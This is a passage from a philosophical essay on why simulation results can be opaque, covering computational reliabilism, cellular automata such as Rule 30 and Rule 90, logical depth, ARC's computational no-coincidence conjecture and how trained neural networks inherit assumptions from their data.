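where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. He treats this equation as one that scientists have to solve numerically, step by step. For small swings, though, sin *θ* is almost equal to *θ*. A physicist who makes this substitution gets an equation with a simple exact solution, *θ*(*t*) = *θ*₀ cos(√(*g*/*L*) *t*), where *θ*₀ is the angle from which she releases the pendulum. Anyone who knows the mathematics can see how the motion depends on *g* and *L*, so San Pedro counts this process as completely transparent.

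He considers the objection that the physicist is no longer running a computer simulation, and replies that this depends on how broadly one defines the term. He takes more seriously the worry that her expertise may itself be opaque, in which case she would only have moved the opacity elsewhere.

The easy solution is also inaccurate at large angles. It implies that a pendulum takes the same time to swing whatever the angle of release. That is nearly true at 10°, where the error is about 0.2%, but a pendulum released at 90° takes 18% longer. If the slower swing surprised somebody, the simplified equation can't explain it, because it leaves out the cause. The full equation has an exact solution, in terms of special functions that mathematicians studied in the nineteenth century, and it accounts for the 18%. San Pedro's example therefore works better than he suggests, though for a different reason.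 Whether people can reach an answer only by step-by-step calculation can depend on how much mathematics they know, and Humphreys agrees that exact solutions remove the opacity.

Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, claims by contrast that some opacity doesn't come from any limitation of the person, so improving her abilities doesn't reduce it and it needs a different explanation. One candidate is a program that overwrites its own history, since even a perfect reasoner can't always recover the earlier states from the last one, but keeping the starting state avoids this problem. A stronger candidate would be a process that no one could shorten, however clever they were.

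### Trusting a result without following it

Durán and Formanek accept that most simulations are opaque and ask why scientists should believe them anyway. They treat a simulation as a long justification of its result. The simulation is opaque to a person who can't access all the steps or can't survey them, where surveying means checking them in a finite time. They borrow the idea from a debate about the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map. Its first proof used a computer to check more than a thousand cases.

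Their solution, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory of knowledge by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. He held that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. If a good espresso came from a reliable machine rather than by luck from a bad one, the next is likely to be good too. Likewise, scientists may believe a simulation's results if it usually gives trustworthy ones, even if nobody can follow how it does so.

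Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification checks that the program solves the model's equations correctly, and validation checks its results against observations.
- Robustness analysis looks for results that appear in several different models, and for the structure those models share.
- The history of earlier implementations shows which methods have succeeded or failed.
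- Experts can judge a simulation from experience, though Durán and Formanek consider this a weak source for most simulations.

These sources have to be reliable too. If the random numbers that scatter the agents in Schelling's model come from a faulty generator, researchers can't trust the pattern of segregation. Durán and Formanek want scientists to be able to justify each method they rely on, but they admit they can't say where this chain of justifications ends. Alvarado objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people who depend on a technical device need to know how it fails, and that its successes may not reveal this.

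Even if computational reliabilism works, it addresses a different question from Morgan's. A good track record for Landman's methods would have been a reason to believe in his gold wire, but it would not have helped him see why the wire formed. Reliability may also help least when a result is surprising, because surprising results often come from conditions in which nobody has tested the program.

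### All the paths through a program

In *Software Intensive Science*, Symons and Horner (2014) argue that software is hard to check for errors by the usual methods because it contains so many conditional instructions. A weather program, for example, might do one thing if the air is below freezing and another if it isn't. Each condition creates branches, and a path is the full sequence of branches the program takes in one run.

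Each two-way fork can double the number of paths through a program, so 100 forks allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Testing them all at a billion paths a second would take about 4 × 10¹³ years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Even a short program can have this many paths, because a single fork inside a loop that repeats 100 times is enough. Many combinations can't occur. For example, a cell that was below freezing at one fork will also be below freezing at the next. But scientific programs contain far more than 100 forks, so ruling out impossible combinations rarely makes the task manageable.

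Scientists normally deal with large numbers by taking a sample. Symons and Horner object that conventional statistics can't describe how errors are distributed in software with many branches, and that only testing every path could. A mistake on one path may not show up on any other, and two almost identical inputs may take different paths.

This seems too strong as a claim about how often a program fails. Suppose a tester tries 3,000 inputs, picked at random from those the program will receive in use, and finds no failures. She can then be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one input in a thousand, however many paths it has. But her tests don't show where the remaining errors are, and the estimate no longer holds if people use the program on a different kind of input, as scientists do when they explore new conditions in the hope of a surprise.

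The number of possible paths therefore makes it very hard to show that a program contains no mistakes, but it doesn't make it harder to trace a result that has already appeared, because a single run takes only one path. A record of that run needs only 100 entries, one for each fork. Its length depends on how long the program ran, not on how many paths it could have taken. Looking for the assumption responsible requires altered runs, each of which adds one path. The people who fixed CESM2 needed only a few of these runs, which they chose because they already suspected the clouds.

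### Behaviour that only a run reveals

When a trace is too long for anyone to follow, a shorter route to the same result would help, but some large-scale behaviour has no such route. In the 1990s the philosopher Mark Bedau called this behaviour weakly emergent, meaning that someone can derive it from the system's rules and circumstances, but only by simulating the system. Anyone who does so has to "crawl the causal web" one step at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts this with strong emergence, in which the whole has powers that nobody could derive from its parts even in principle.

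The standard illustrations come from the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that the mathematician John Conway invented around 1970. Cells on a square grid are live or dead. At each step, a dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, a live cell survives if two or three are, and every other cell is dead. One arrangement of five live cells, the R-pentomino, grows and changes irregularly for 1,103 steps before it settles into stable and blinking shapes, with a few small patterns moving away forever. People found this number by running the pattern, and nobody seems to know another way to get it.

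Under Bedau's definition, a behaviour isn't weakly emergent if a short derivation of it exists, even if nobody has found one. The algebra of Rule 90 gives a short derivation of its collapse at step 1,024, so the collapse isn't weakly emergent, and it wasn't before anyone knew the algebra. This makes the definition hard to apply, because someone who can't find a short derivation may have missed one.

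In 1999 the computer scientists Edmund Ronald, Moshe Sipper and Mathieu Capcarrère proposed a test that depends on the observer. It has these conditions:

1. **Design.** Somebody builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts in one language.
2. **Observation.** An observer who knows the design completely describes the running system's overall behaviour in another language.
3. **Surprise.** The connection between the two isn't obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

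The glider, Life's most famous pattern, easily counts as emergent for a newcomer. The rules refer only to cells and their neighbours, but she sees an object that travels diagonally, one cell every four steps. Once she has worked through the four steps on paper, the connection between the rules and the movement is obvious, and the glider is no longer emergent for her.

The glider fits Morgan's claim well, since the observer is surprised and then explains the result in terms of the rules. The R-pentomino fits less well. Its observer can also go through all 1,103 steps, but she will probably still not know why the pattern takes that many to settle. The test doesn't distinguish the two patterns until somebody tries to explain them, whereas Bedau's definition does so from the start, if he is right that some behaviour can be derived only by running the model.

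### Rule 30

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can learn its outcome much faster than by running it. His favourite example is Rule 30, which differs from Rule 90 only in its table of eight answers. Each cell looks at itself and its right-hand neighbour. If either is live, the cell takes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's value, and otherwise it copies that value. From a single live cell, the first steps are:

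| Step | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Regular stripes appear near the left-hand edge of the growing triangle, but much of the rest looks random. The middle column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, looks so random that Wolfram's company used it to generate random numbers in its software.

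In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of these questions about the middle column:

- Does it ever settle into a repeating cycle?
- Do 0s and 1s occur equally often in the long run?
- Does finding its value at step *n* always take an amount of work at least proportional to *n*?

He had already computed the first billion values, which never settled into a cycle and were almost exactly half 1s, but this proves nothing about later values. Nobody won any of the prizes in the first five years. The last question is about irreducibility. Running Rule 30 in the obvious way takes around *n*² cell updates to reach step *n*, so the millionth value takes about a trillion updates. For Rule 90, the binary digits of a cell's step and position are enough to calculate its value. No one has found a similar shortcut for Rule 30, but that doesn't prove that none exists.

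Some things can still be proved about Rule 30, however. The mathematician Erica Jen proved that no two neighbouring columns can both settle into a cycle. Anyone who knows a cell's value, its next value and the value of its right-hand neighbour can work out the value of its left-hand neighbour. So if two neighbouring columns both repeat every *p* steps from some moment on, the column to their left must do the same, and so must every column further left. But the pattern spreads left by only one cell per step. A column far enough away therefore stays dead for more than *p* steps after that moment and then comes alive, which a column that repeats every *p* steps can't do.

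Jen's proof covers infinitely many steps without running any of them, and it shows why the result holds. It doesn't settle Wolfram's first question, because the middle column might repeat while its neighbours do not. But it does show that a process may be irreducible, with no shortcut to its particular outcomes, and still have general features that people can understand. Even if each value in the middle column needed a full calculation, there could still be a short proof that half of them are 1s.

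### What mathematicians have proved

Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is irreducible, but mathematicians have proved limits on what programs can predict. In 1936 Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, it would be possible to write a second program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted. It would run forever if the prediction was that it would stop, and stop if the prediction was that it would run forever. The predictor would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Questions that no program can answer correctly in every case are called undecidable.

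This result carries over to some cellular automata. Conway and his colleagues showed that the Game of Life is universal, meaning that its patterns can carry out any computation. So no program can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Matthew Cook later proved that Rule 110, which belongs to the same family of 256 rules as Rule 90, is also universal.

A similar argument limits shortcuts for runs of a fixed length. Suppose a predictor could find the state of any program after *t* steps in far fewer than *t* steps. A program could then run the predictor on itself, get the answer before step *t*, and do something else at that step, making the prediction wrong. So there is no general method for skipping ahead, and in that sense irreducible processes exist. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published theorems of this kind in 1965.

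But these proofs concern every program at once, and the programs they construct are designed to defeat a predictor. They leave open whether there is a shortcut for a particular automaton with a particular starting state, a climate model or a simulated sheet of gold. Wolfram fills the gap with a conjecture, the principle of computational equivalence. He suggests that almost any process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple is capable of equally sophisticated computation, so irreducibility should be common in nature and in models. The principle is too loosely stated to prove as it stands, and appearances can mislead, since Rule 90's pattern also looks complicated to someone who doesn't know the algebra.

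Undecidability applies even less directly to real simulations, because it requires unlimited time and memory and a computer has a fixed number of bits. A deterministic program on such a machine must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so an observer who watched for long enough could in principle answer any question about its long-run behaviour. Again, this may be impossible in practice, since a machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

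A surprising output has normally appeared after a finite number of steps, so anyone can confirm how it arose by running the program again. Undecidability affects follow-up questions, such as whether the same output would ever have appeared under a different assumption. If the altered run hasn't produced that output after a million steps, it may still do so at the next one.

### Leaving out the details

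The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that an irreducible process can still be predictable in outline. They divided the rows of various cellular automata into blocks of cells and replaced each block with a single cell, using a fixed procedure. They then looked for a new rule that would correctly update the shortened rows without using the original cells.

Rule 146, which produces patterns that look chaotic, shows how this can work. A cell becomes live if it and both its neighbours are live, or if it is dead and exactly one neighbour is live. Suppose we group the cells in threes and call a block full if all three are live. Three neighbouring cells can all be live only if the five cells centred on them were live one step earlier, the seven centred on them two steps earlier, and the nine centred on them three steps earlier. A block is therefore full only if it and the blocks on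 either side were full three steps earlier. In the shortened version, full regions lose one block at each end every three original steps, and no other block becomes full. Anyone can predict this for any number of steps from the starting widths of the full regions.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found simplifications of this general kind for 240 of the 256 rules, including Rule 110. Since Rule 110 is universal, no method can predict all of its details, but some of its larger-scale behavior follows a simpler rule. Similarly, physicists can predict how fast Weinberg's glass of water will cool without following a single molecule.

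The result has limits. They could not simplify 16 rules, including Rule 30, and did not know whether no simplification exists or they had just tried only small blocks. Some simplifications also discard almost everything of interest. A long row of random cells contains few full blocks, so the simplified version of Rule 146 soon goes blank while the real pattern continues. An investigator also can't choose freely what to leave out. If the surprise is a gold wire a few atoms thick, a description that averages over thousands of atoms will not contain it.

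### Which kinds of tracing survive

An irreducible computation is still determined by its rules and starting state. Rule 30's table and its single live cell fix every later row, and irreducibility would be uninteresting if they did not. A machine can also record every step, and people can inspect any part of that record and use a second program to check the rest. But they can't follow a long record from beginning to end, so only an investigator with unlimited time could trace every simulation step by step.

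Attributing a surprise to an assumption takes more computation when the process is irreducible. The investigator can't reason her way to the result of an altered run, so she has to simulate it, which takes as much computation as the original. This may hardly matter if she has a fast computer and a good idea of which assumption is responsible, but it can stop her entirely if each run takes months. She can still show that changing an assumption removed the surprise within the time she simulated, but for some systems no general method could show that the change removed it for good.

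Explanation is affected most, because some results may have no derivation except the run, and Morgan's argument requires more than that. But the theorems don't show that any of the surprises in earlier sections is such a result. Lenhard's claim that nobody could see how the Schrödinger equation led to the gold wire was about what physicists could do at the time. Somebody may yet find the right larger-scale description, as physicists did for heat. No general test can determine in advance whether such a description exists, so a puzzled modeller can only look for one, and failing to find it is weak evidence that there isn't one.

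## Whether every striking regularity has a reason

The R-pentomino takes 1,103 steps to settle, and hardly anyone would ask why it takes 1,103 and not 1,104. But when Rule 90's pattern collapses at step 1,024, only the two end cells are live, out of 1,025 places that could be. If coin tosses had decided the 1,023 places between them, the chance of every one being dead would be about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. A person who saw that row without knowing the algebra would still be sure there was a reason for it. So Morgan's claim might hold for results this orderly, even if many ordinary outputs have no explanation apart from the run.

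### Short descriptions and quick routes

By one precise definition, a result is orderly if it has a description shorter than itself. Few strings of 0s and 1s do. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits but only 2⁹⁰ − 1 descriptions of 89 bits or fewer, so fewer than 1 in 1,024 of the strings can have a description more than 10 bits shorter. The same limit applies to strings of any length. The length of the shortest program that prints a string is called its Kolmogorov complexity.

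Every long output of a short program has a low Kolmogorov complexity for its length, so low complexity alone does not show that a regularity has a hidden reason. The first billion values in Rule 30's middle column take up a billion bits, while the rule, the starting cell and an instruction to print a billion values take up a few thousand at most. The column still looks random, and its short description reflects only the undisputed fact that the program and its input determine the output.

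There may be no quick way to compute the values from that description. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of how long such a computation must take, which he called logical depth. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), he treats the shortest program for an object as its most plausible history, and the program's running time as the number of steps in that history. If a program can be compressed by *s* bits, he counts those bits as ad hoc assumptions. An object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps is compressible by at least *s* bits. Antunes, Souto and Vitanyi (2017) describe depth as the least time in which a program that is not too compressible can compute the string.

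A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A string of coin tosses is normally shallow too, because it can't be compressed much, so a program that contains the whole string is about as short as any other and prints it quickly. Row 1,024 of Rule 90 is shallow because the algebra gives a short, fast way to produce it. Rule 30's middle column is deep if the automaton is irreducible. A program that contains the billion values would print them quickly, but nearly all of its bits would be ad hoc.

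Depth therefore measures how much computation it takes to get from a short description to the output. It doesn't identify the results that seem to call for a reason. Rule 90's row is striking even though it is shallow, and Rule 30's column, which may be deep, looks like coin tosses. Identifying such results requires asking how likely they would have been by chance.

### Gowers's principle

Mathematicians ask this question about statements they can't prove. *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (Gowers, 2023) considers the widespread belief that π is normal, meaning that every sequence of digits appears in it as often as it would in a random string. Nobody has proved this, or even ruled out that the digits are all 0s and 1s from some point on, but the first 62.8 trillion digits show no sign of a pattern. Gowers argues that any bias would need a reason, and that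 almost every reason he can imagine would make the bias obvious within the first million digits. More generally, he holds that an "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics always has a reason.

One example is the number *e*^(π√163), which equals 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925 to fourteen decimal places. Someone who calculated only twelve places would take it for a whole number. Number theory shows that it is the sum of 640,320³, 744 and further terms that are all extremely small, which explains both why it is so close to a whole number and why the row of 9s eventually stops.

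Ordinary coincidences need no reason. Gowers took five digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰, added them to a million and got 1,006,441, which is prime. Only about 7% of numbers of that size are prime, but nobody would look for an explanation. He also limits the principle to statements that are sufficiently natural. Without this limit, a person could invent thousands of odd statements and pick one that happened to be true.

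A simulation's output is a mathematical fact about its program, so the principle should apply to simulations too. But it is hard to test, because its defenders can always say that an unexplained coincidence has a reason nobody has found yet.

### A conjecture about circuits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety, has tried to state the principle precisely enough that it could be false. Eric Neyman set out ARC's version in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns circuits, which pass a fixed number of bits through layers of simple gates. Any computer run of limited length amounts to a large circuit, so restricting the principle to circuits excludes little.

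The circuits are reversible, meaning that every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so one can work back from any output to its input. A circuit *C* takes in 3*n* bits and puts out 3*n* bits. It has the property *P* if no input that ends in *n* zeros gives an output that also ends in *n* zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a verification algorithm *V* that receives a circuit and an advice string, runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size), and meets these conditions:

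- For every *C* that has *P*, there is an advice string, of length polynomial in the size of *C*, that makes *V* accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such string exists.

A circuit that flips every bit has the property, because an input ending in *n* zeros becomes an output ending in *n* ones. The advice could simply be that each of the last *n* wires has a NOT gate.

For a circuit without any such structure, the property is extremely unlikely. Take *n* = 20, which means 60 wires. About a trillion inputs (2⁴⁰) end in 20 zeros. Researchers conjecture that sufficiently deep random reversible circuits behave like random shufflings of all the possible inputs. If so, each of the trillion has a chance of 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million, of giving an output that ends in 20 zeros. About a million of them should do so, and the chance that none does is roughly

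(1 − 2^−20)^(2^40) ≈ *e*^(−2^20),

or about 1 in 10^455,000. For other values of *n*, it is about *e*^(−2^*n*).

Even this chance would mean little if there were enough circuits to search through. ARC's researchers explain why in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*. Ten bits can specify any one of 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true without needing a reason. A coincidence is outrageous only if it is too improbable for the number of possibilities to account for it. Neyman suggests circuits with *n*² layers of *n* gates, where each gate carries out one of the 40,320 reversible functions of three bits. For *n* = 20 there are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits, so chance alone should not give even one of them the property. Rule 90's row is outrageous by the same standard, because choosing one of 256 rules and one of the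 first 1,024 steps takes only 18 bits, far too few to account for 1,023 dead cells.

Neyman rejected simpler versions of the conjecture. The first concerned circuits with a single output bit that always output 1. But many random circuits of that sort always give the same output, so the coincidence isn't outrageous. *V* could also work without advice, by testing a few random inputs. The next version used circuits that never output all zeros, which solved the sampling problem, but the coincidence still wasn't outrageous. Reversible circuits seem to solve both problems.

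*V* may accept some circuits that lack the property, so it is not a proof checker. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2*n* without any pattern. The first *n* bits then don't affect the end of the output, and only 2^*n* settings of the other bits end in *n* zeros. Each of these has a 1 in 2^*n* chance of producing an output that ends in *n* zeros, so on average one of them does, and the chance that none does is about 37%. *V* has to accept all such circuits that have the property, and may be unable to distinguish them from the rest. The advice then explains why the property is no longer surprising, without showing that the circuit has it.

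The 99% figure allows for such mistakes. If *V* had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This is roughly the claim that if there are short proofs that some searches have a solution, there are also short proofs that other searches have none. Most complexity theorists think this is false, and so does ARC.

ARC cares about the conjecture because of neural networks. A trained network makes far fewer errors on its training data than a random network would, and ARC wants to find the structure responsible. It hopes to use that structure to estimate how often a network will do something dangerous, and to notice when a network behaves well for the wrong reasons. According to Neyman, the belief that such structure can always be found in principle rests on the no-coincidence principle, and ARC might change direction if the conjecture proved false.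 But ARC only requires that algorithms can use the explanations, not that people can understand them, so even a true conjecture would not guarantee explanations in Morgan's sense, which an economist could grasp.

### Counting surprise in bits

The conjecture requires advice to exist but doesn't measure how good that advice is. Jacob Hilton proposed a measure in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). It treats surprise as improbability and counts it in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. The total is the surprise of the explanation itself, meaning how many things in it just happened to work out, plus the surprise that remains after the explanation.

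Hilton's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each true or false. The inputs feed two halves. Each half has seven AND and OR gates, plus NOT gates on some wires, and a final gate combines the halves. The circuit looks random, but its output is true for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What the investigator has noticed | Bits spent | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
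| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, the result is as surprising as correctly calling 256 coin tosses in a row. An OR gate gives TRUE for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so stating that the last gate is an OR takes one bit and reduces the surprise by almost 150 bits. The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern. Where the original inputs enter, a wire in one half has a NOT gate exactly when its counterpart in the other half doesn't. Further on, either both wires have one or neither does. This pattern tends to make the halves disagree, which raises the chance that at least one is true from 75% to about 78%. But specifying it takes one bit for each of the 15 pairs of wires, so the net reduction in surprise is less than a tenth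 of a bit.

She gains far more once she notices that every AND gate in one half corresponds to an OR gate in the other. Denying "A and B" is the same as asserting "not A or not B", so the two halves always give opposite outputs, and at least one is always true. This proof takes only 23 bits. The pattern of NOT gates was almost worthless alone but is essential to the proof, much as the effect of one change to a climate model can depend on another.

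Hilton could also tell when to stop looking for explanations. He had built the circuit by choosing one half at random, making the other half its negation and joining the two with an OR gate, which fixed 23 two-way choices. The explanation also takes 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a better one.

These figures depend on the initial assumption that AND and OR are equally likely, and there is no agreed way to choose such assumptions for circuits in general. People may also learn very little from an explanation that meets the method's standard. If a neural network has memorised unrelated facts, Hilton accepts a lookup table of those facts as a good enough explanation, provided no other explanation has a lower total.

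### Reasons beyond proof and discovery

In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can prove every true statement about whole numbers. Other statements have proofs that are far too long to write down. Critics in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* argued that some outrageous coincidences must be among these statements. ARC replies that a reason doesn't have to be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a good informal argument for this, but their proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

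One critic answered that any formal system of informal arguments would have gaps, and that most true statements have no explanation beyond the fact that somebody checked them. That may well be right, but it threatens the principle only if some of these unexplained statements are also wildly improbable. The critic's sort of example, an automaton that happens to stop after exactly 100 steps, is not wildly improbable.

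A counterexample would also be hard to establish. To show that a family of circuits has the property but no good advice, a mathematician would have to prove that the circuits have the property, and that proof could serve as the advice. She would instead need an indirect argument that every verifier fails on some circuit, without identifying which. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) points out that any refutation would also prove P ≠ NP, which would settle the most famous open problem in computer science. Neyman suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics either, because nobody could strictly rule out a circuit that has the property by luck.

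Cryptography raises a different problem, since people can hide structure on purpose. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of rewriting a program so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from the new version than from its inputs and outputs. If somebody used it on a circuit whose structure gives it the property *P*, an investigator with only the rewritten circuit might never find out why *P* holds. The conjecture could still be true, because it requires only that good advice exists. The advice could contain the original circuit, the reason it has the property and the random choices used in the rewriting. *V* could then repeat the rewriting and check that the result matches the rewritten circuit.

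A reason can exist, be short and be easy to check, and still be practically impossible to find. Bennett calls an object cryptic if it is computationally difficult to work out a nearly shortest program for it from the object alone. A modeller already has a short program for her output, but the explanation she wants is a different description, which may be just as hard to find. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives reasons to think that two quite different mechanisms could produce similar behaviour with no efficient way to tell which was at work.

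The direct evidence for the conjecture is thin. ARC's researchers generated small reversible circuits that had the property and found that the reason was obvious from looking at them. They acknowledge that this may not be true of large ones.

### Attempts since 2025

Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. Before turning to circuits, ARC proved an easier version about random networks whose points are divided into three groups. The outrageous coincidence in this version is that a network has far too many triangles. Given short advice, a verifier can always detect the excess, even if it has only enough time to read the list of links. ARC found this result relatively uninteresting and wanted a richer setting.

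*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself, given an extra assumption about how one problem translates into another. In the stronger version, the verifier can reject as close to 100% of the circuits without the property as one likes, though it might be much slower. The paper's author is still inclined to think the conjecture is false. An undated set of working notes, *refuting NCP*, also expresses doubt that the principle holds in general, but the attempts it describes to find a counterexample failed.

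ARC has meanwhile moved to a more practical goal, which it describes in *Competing with sampling*. The usual way to estimate a network's average behaviour is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs. ARC wants to do at least as well by calculating from the network's internal numbers, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports a method that beats sampling for a simple type of network, on average over random settings of those numbers. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure that the method must take into account. ARC plans to record this structure during training, since obfuscation suggests that it may be impossible to recover afterwards.

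ARC's current guess about how to record the reason for a regularity involves both description length and running time. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, can be described very briefly by giving the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. But the only known way to get the finished network from that description is to repeat the training. ARC suggests that a useful record might add a series of longer programs, each faster to run than the last. It says it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case.

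## What is built into a model that learns from data

AlphaZero's builders wrote its learning procedure and supplied the rules of each game, but training produced the numbers that the finished program uses to choose between moves. Morgan's argument assumes that whoever builds a model also supplies its assumptions, so learned models test the argument in a way that ordinary simulations don't.

### How training sets the parameters

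A neural network is a long formula that turns input numbers into output numbers by multiplying, adding and applying a few simple functions. Its builders choose the architecture, which is the form of the formula, and an objective, which measures how wrong an output is. They collect data, often examples of inputs with the correct outputs. They also choose an optimiser, a procedure that adjusts the formula's parameters to make the outputs less wrong. A random seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the examples.

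The formula *wx*, which has a single parameter, *w*, can illustrate one step of training. Suppose the only example has input 2 and correct output 6, and the objective is the square of the error. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The optimiser calculates how steeply the squared error changes with *w*. At *w* = 1 the squared error falls at a rate of 16 per unit of *w*, so the optimiser raises *w* by a small fraction of 16. If that fraction is 0.05, *w* becomes 1.8, the output rises to 3.6 and the squared error drops to 5.76. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3, a value that nobody entered into the program but that anyone could work out from the example.

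Large language models, which continue a text piece by piece, go through the same loop with billions of parameters. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. These layers determine the result:

| Layer | Example from a language model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The number of layers and how they connect | The builders |
| Objective | Give a high probability to the token that really came next | The builders |
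| Data | Web pages, books and computer code | Mostly people who never heard of the model |
| Optimiser | How far to move the parameters at each step | The builders |
| Seed | The starting parameters and the order of the texts | An arbitrary choice |
| Code and hardware | The order in which processors add numbers | Programmers and engineers |
| Parameters | Billions of numbers | Training |

In later rounds, builders often train the model on its own answers, after people or other programs have scored them. Those answers also follow from the earlier layers and the scores.

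Determination therefore holds for learned models much as it does for simulations. Anyone with the data, the code, the seed and the exact order of arithmetic could repeat the training and get the same parameters. The order of arithmetic is easy to overlook, but it can change a model's output. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a trained language model the same request 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. The software grouped requests to save time, and the size of the group changed the order in which it added numbers. When they fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

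### Two networks for Rule 90

Someone who knows all the data may still be unable to say what the finished network will do. Rule 90 makes a cell live if exactly one of its neighbours is live, so four examples cover every case. A network with nine parameters can fit them perfectly, and it can do so in more than one way. If *l* and *r* are the values of the left and right neighbours, and max(*z*, 0) means *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise, these are two of the solutions:

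- max(*l* + *r*, 0) − 2 max(*l* + *r* − 1, 0)
- max(*l* − *r*, 0) + max(*r* − *l*, 0)

When both neighbours are live, the upper formula gives 2 − 2 and the lower one gives 0 + 0, so the cell is dead either way. The formulas also agree on the other three examples, so either could run Rule 90 forever without a mistake. But if each neighbour is set to one half, a value no cell has, the upper formula gives 1 and the lower one gives 0.

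Both formulas have an error of zero, so the optimiser wouldn't change either. Which one a training run reaches, if it reaches either, depends on the starting parameters and therefore on the seed. The builder can't tell from reading all four examples what her network will do with one half, but she can tell from the parameters, because there are only nine and the formulas are short enough to understand. The lower formula, for instance, measures the difference between the neighbours.

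### Data that nobody has read

A programmer can reread her code to find an assumption she has forgotten, but no one could read all the data used to train a large language model. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute without a break roughly 200,000 years to read. Developers filter the data with other programs and can search it for particular phrases, but a search can miss things they didn't think to look for.

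The builders chose the training data, and in that sense they put every sentence into the model. But they did not assert those sentences, many of which contradict each other. An economist who assumes that firms maximise profits can drop the assumption and see what changes. A single sentence in the training data does not correspond to an assumption that can be dropped in this way, because it slightly changes a great many parameters and later sentences change them again.

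Data can also carry an assumption that no individual record contains. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) discusses the risk scores that some courts use in bail and sentencing decisions to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. These scores often rely on the number of previous arrests. If police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same offence, the scores will reproduce that difference. An investigator who looked only at the algorithm and the code would not find the cause, because the difference comes from how police made the recorded arrests.

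So the premise that builders know their constraints is false for models like these, and it was already doubtful for large simulations. Morgan's defenders could fall back on the weaker premise that somebody could look up any given item of data. Builders who kept the data could do this, but most of the work is in knowing which items to look up.

### Whether a learned model can confound

Morgan applied the term "confounding" only to experiments because they contain a piece of the real world. Training data contain records of that world. If economists trained a network on prices from thousands of real markets, the buyers' and sellers' bargaining habits would help set its parameters, even though no economist had written them down.

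Observations of the cosmic microwave background set only the starting state of the simulated universe, and physicists supplied the rules for how it changed over time. In a learned model, measurements also help set the rules. The output may then conflict with a theory because the theory was not used to produce it.

*Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) describes a possible example. Deep Patient, a system that Riccardo Miotto and colleagues published in 2016, learned from large numbers of hospital records to predict patients' future illnesses. It predicted several, including schizophrenia, attention-deficit disorder and severe diabetes, more accurately than competing models. Sullivan calls the results surprising, and the engineers who design such networks can't fully explain how the networks arrive at an output. If the theory of schizophrenia gives no reason to expect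 the illness to show up in ordinary records years in advance, the result is confounding in Morgan's sense, meaning both surprising and unexplained.

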